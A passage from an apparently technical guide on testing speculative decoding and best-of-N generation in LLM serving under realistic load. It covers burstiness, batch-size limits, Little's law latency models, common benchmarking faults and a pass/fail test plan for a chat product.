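2. Run every version in the serving engine that the product uses, and tune the ordinary version as carefully as the new one.
3. Replay recorded traffic with its real arrival times, prompt lengths and answer lengths.
4. Start with one request at a time and raise the request rate in steps until each version breaks a limit.
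5. At every rate, report the median and 99th percentile of time to first visible text and of TPOT, together with goodput and answer quality.

Goodput here means the number of requests per second that the server completes within all the limits. Papers sometimes use the word for a weaker measure. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tokens per second with no latency limit, so a server could score well even if every user had a long wait.

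Recorded arrival times matter because queues form during bursts. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. It measured burstiness as the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and it was often higher in the real traffic. Within a day, a model's average prompt length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 and its average answer length by a factor of up to 1.46.

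A role-playing chat service showed no bursts on the day examined, probably because people were typing the messages. Poisson arrivals, which MLPerf's server scenario uses according to Red Hat, may therefore suit a product with only human users, but they are a poor model for one that also takes requests from other companies' software. A team without enough logs can generate traffic with ServeGen's open-source tool, which simulates individual clients and combines their requests.

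A realistic test also needs to vary answer lengths. Xiang and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fits these lengths well for most models. If the average were 400 tokens, one answer in a hundred would exceed 1,840 tokens, and a test that fixes every answer at 400 would leave those out.

The quality check should use answers from the loaded server. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, ran Llama-3.1-8B without random sampling or speculation. Its average answer length still fell from 737 tokens at a batch size of 1 to 674 at a batch size of 32, which they attribute to small numerical differences in how the GPU runs each batch.

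### Why a gain on one request can vanish

Speculative decoding relies on idle arithmetic capacity, which batching also uses up. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding*, express the limit as

draft tokens per request ≤ (arithmetic rate / memory bandwidth) / batch size

For an A100, the ratio in brackets is about 153. The GPU can therefore check about 153 draft tokens for a single user in almost no added time, but fewer than ten per user with 16 users, and about two per user with 64.

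Parallel candidates use the same capacity as drafted tokens, which runs out at about 295 tokens per pass on the running example's H100. With best-of-4 and four-token drafts, each candidate needs five tokens per pass, four drafted and one that the pass itself produces. That is 20 tokens per user, so the capacity runs out at about 14 users. Two papers that tested drafting and best-of-4 separately, each with one user, could both correctly report that the extra work added almost no latency.

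### Measurements at larger batch sizes

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues tested speculative decoding in vLLM on H100s, with the engine's default optimisations on. Several of their tests used EAGLE, which drafts with a small extra layer attached to the large model. They also used another engine, SGLang, to test tree drafts, which propose alternatives at each position. *ChainFlow* (2026) reports a similar test of a tree drafter that sends 33 tokens per request to the large model. The table gives speed relative to ordinary decoding at the same load.

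| Source | Model and task | Light load | Heavier load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B with EAGLE, school mathematics | 1.73 at batch size 1 | 1.21 at 128 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-70B with EAGLE, chat | 1.96 at batch size 1 | 1.72 at 32 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B with a 21-token tree, school mathematics | 1.85 at batch size 1 | Below 1 at 64 |
| *ChainFlow* | Qwen3.5-4B with a 33-token tree | 1.85 with 1 request | 0.94 with 8, 0.45 with 128 |
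| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B with EAGLE-3, coding agent | Over 2.5 at a maximum batch size of 1 | Below 1 above 32 |

Tree drafts lose their advantage first because the large model rejects most of their tokens. In the Qwen3-8B test, it accepted 41.5% of the tokens drafted in a three-token chain but only 9.5% of those in the 21-token tree. The chain stayed faster than ordinary decoding at every batch size.

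Papers often report the number of accepted tokens per pass, but it is a poor guide to speed under load. In the *ChainFlow* test, it stayed between 2.77 and 2.85 while the speedup turned into a slowdown. *Contextual Correction of Parallel Drafts for Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes two drafters whose accepted tokens per pass also barely changed, yet at the highest load both were slower than the simpler drafter they were meant to improve on.

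The figure of over 2.5 in the last row is for EAGLE-3, a newer version of EAGLE, not for AgentSpec. AgentSpec, which drafts by reusing text from the same part of an agent's earlier work, stayed faster than ordinary decoding at every batch size tested. EAGLE-3's speed also depended on the task. With a maximum batch size of 256, it ran at 0.80 to 0.98 times the speed of ordinary decoding on four agent workloads, but at 1.12 times on a mixed set of tasks such as conversation and translation. A team therefore can't assume that a speedup measured on one kind of prompt will hold for its own prompts.

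### When the gain survives

Engineers at Meta found a less consistent pattern. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (Tang, Fu et al., 2025) reports that the speedup for Llama-3.1-8B was greater at large batch sizes than at small ones, while the speedup for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, fell as the batch grew. Across their models, speculation still gave a speedup of 1.4 to 2.0 times at large batch sizes. Another team might not get these results from standard software, because the engineers had optimised Meta's internal engine heavily for speculation. For example, they removed points where the CPU waited for the GPU to finish and chose a draft shape to suit the current batch size.

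Long contexts keep decoding limited by memory bandwidth even in large batches, because reading the KV cache takes up most of the time. *Seeing What Matters, Verifying What Pays* (2026) summarises earlier work on a system called MagicDec that supports this. The server reads a user's cache once per pass, however many of that user's draft tokens it checks, so drafts save cache reads as well as weight fetches.

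The step-time estimate for the running example's H100 shows how large this effect could be. In each row, full-length requests fill the cache, drafts are four tokens long, and drafting time is excluded.

| Prompt length | Users | Ordinary step | Step with drafts | Speedup if 80% of draft tokens pass | Speedup if 60% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 819 | 29 ms | 82 ms | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 tokens | 292 | 21 ms | 40 ms | 1.8 | 1.2 |
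| 8,000 tokens | 48 | 21 ms | 21 ms | 3.4 | 2.3 |

A better drafter also helps. *ReTrace* (2026) reports that with 32 simultaneous requests on one A800 GPU, its method sped up decoding by a factor of 1.62, while EAGLE-3 was slower than ordinary decoding.

The best evidence from live traffic comes from DeepSeek's *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The company had drafted only one token per pass because longer drafts of fixed length reduced total throughput under heavy load. The DSpark method estimates how likely each draft token is to be accepted and checks fewer of them as the server fills up. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it generated each user's text 60 to 85% faster at the same total throughput. This gain is over the one-token system, so the gain over ordinary decoding should be larger.

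The same paper also reports a much larger gain. When every user had to receive at least 120 tokens per second, DSpark's total throughput was 661% higher than the old system's. But the old system could serve only a very small batch at that speed, and Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a typical speedup.

### Estimating the load with Little's law

An operator doesn't set the batch size on a live server. It depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes, according to Little's law:

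average requests in progress = requests per second × average seconds per request

If the server in the running example receives 10 requests per second and each takes 8.5 s, it is handling 85 at a time. If a new method slows each answer to 12 s, the number rises to 120, which lengthens every decode step and slows the answers further.

Kong, Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, turned this feedback into a formula in May 2026. They assume that a request takes C₁ seconds on an empty server, plus C₂ seconds for each request in progress. Substituting Little's law gives

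average latency = C₁ / (1 − requests per second × C₂)

Suppose C₁ is 4 s and C₂ is 0.05 s. Speculative decoding halves C₁ to 2 s but raises C₂ to 0.06 s, because the server also processes draft tokens that it later rejects.

| Requests per second | Ordinary latency | Ordinary requests in progress | Latency with speculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0 s | Almost none | 2.0 s | 2.0 |
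| 5 | 5.3 s | 27 | 2.9 s | 1.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 s | 80 | 5.0 s | 1.6 |
| 15 | 16.0 s | 240 | 20.0 s | 0.8 |

A test at 5 requests per second would suggest that the gain is safe, yet it disappears at about 14.

Kong and colleagues checked the formula against vLLM on A100s, at nine request rates for each setting. Speculation always lowered C₁ and usually raised C₂, except when the large model accepted nearly every draft token. Longer drafts worked best for a single request but slowed the server more under load, so a draft length tuned on one request is probably too long for a busy server.

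The formula is useful for planning because two measurements are enough for a first estimate. If a request takes 4 s alone and 8 s at 10 requests per second, C₂ is (1 − 4/8) / 10 = 0.05 s. The formula describes average latency below saturation, and the experiments used a constant request rate, so it can't replace testing under bursty traffic.

### Faults to look for in a speed claim

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) lists eight common faults in tests of serving systems, including the first and third below. The others below matter particularly for decode-time alignment.

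| Fault | What it hides | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised baseline | How much of the gain comes from better software | Both versions in the same engine, with equal tuning |
| Single-user test | The cost of extra tokens once idle capacity runs out | Results at several request rates |
| Averages without tails | Long waits and pauses for some users | Median, 99th percentile and longest pause |
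| Uncounted reward-model GPUs | Hardware that could have served ordinary requests | The same number of GPUs for every version |
| Total time in place of first text | A long silence before the answer appears | Time to first visible text |

A weak baseline can account for most of a reported gain. Agrawal and colleagues praise NanoFlow's developers for showing this openly. The system's throughput was 1.91 times the baseline's, but its central idea contributed only 16% when tested separately, and general engineering accounted for most of the rest. The comparison between Speculative Rejection and best-of-N also used an unoptimised baseline.

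Even in light traffic, a method that lowers median latency can raise tail latency. Agrawal and colleagues tested speculative decoding on Llama-3-70B with one request every four seconds. Compared with ordinary decoding, the median time per output token fell by a factor of 1.3, but the 99th percentile rose by a factor of 1.16. The first token also came later because the draft model had to process the prompt too.

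Dividing total time by the number of tokens can also hide a delay. If two requests each wait 10 s in a queue and then generate a token every 20 ms, a ten-token answer averages 1.02 s per token and a 1,000-token answer averages 0.03 s, even though both users waited 10 s for the first word.

A method that runs its reward model on a second GPU should be compared with an ordinary system that also has two GPUs. In the Little's law example, splitting 10 requests per second between two ordinary servers cuts latency from 8.0 to 5.3 s without a new method.

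### A test plan for the running example

Suppose a developer claims that speculative decoding doubles the speed of blockwise best-of-4. The chat product runs Llama-3.1-8B, chooses among 20-token blocks and receives 5 requests per second at its busiest. The team has two H100s and compares three versions:

- **Version A** streams a single ordinary answer, with a copy of the model on each GPU.
- **Version B** uses blockwise best-of-4, with the generator on one GPU and the reward model on the other.
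- **Version C** adds Llama-3.2-1B to version B as a draft model that proposes four tokens at a time.

A rough prediction helps the team spot mistakes in the test. At 10.5 s per answer, Little's law gives about 53 users at a time, or 212 sequences. If 80% of draft tokens pass, the step-time estimate with drafting included gives a generation speedup of 2.1 for one user but only 1.3 for 53. If 60% pass, the speedups are 1.4 and 0.9. Scoring adds about 0.1 s per block with or without drafts, so even at 80% the whole answer would arrive only about 1.2 times faster at the busiest time. The developer's claim could therefore be accurate for one user but of little use to this product.

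The team replays a recorded busy period, adjusting the gaps between requests to reach 1, 3, 5 and 7 requests per second, and then continues upwards until every version has broken a limit. Each run needs about 10,000 requests, so that 100 of them fall beyond the 99th percentile. At 5 requests per second, that takes 33 minutes. Version C passes if it meets all of these thresholds at that rate:

| Measure | Pass | Fail | What to try after a failure |
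|---|---|---|---|
| First visible text, median | 1 s or less | Over 1 s | A shorter first block |
| First visible text, 99th percentile | 2 s or less | Over 2 s | Fewer candidates when the server is busy |
| TPOT, median | 40 ms or less | Over 40 ms | Fewer candidates or shorter drafts |
| TPOT, 99th percentile | 100 ms or less | Over 100 ms | The same, or more GPUs |
| Answers that leave someone reading 5 tokens per second without text | Under 1% | 1% or more | A larger display buffer |
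| Goodput, counting requests within 2 s and 100 ms per token | At least 4.95 requests per second | Under 4.95 | More GPUs, or version A |
| Win rate against version A | At least 54% | Under 54% | A better reward model, or version A |
| Win rate against version B | At least 47% | Under 47% | A search for errors in the drafting code |
| Time to complete an answer, compared with version B | At least 1.1 times faster | Under 1.1 times | Version B without drafts |

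The first three limits come from the chat product's budget. The 100 ms limit is the one MLCommons sets for this model in MLPerf's server scenario. But MLPerf's throughput results are a poor guide to this product's capacity because the benchmark's news summaries average only 73 tokens.

MLCommons also requires a system to keep 99% of the reference model's accuracy score. That rule doesn't work for reward scores, which have no natural zero, so the plan uses win rates from a judge that wasn't used to choose the answers. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A 54% win rate against version A is therefore unlikely to be chance, and a 47% win rate against version B is consistent with no difference.

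The team should also double the request rate for one minute and record how soon the time to first visible text falls back below 2 s. If version C passes at 1 and 3 requests per second but fails at 5, the server could use it when load is low, then turn off drafting or reduce the number of candidates as load rises.
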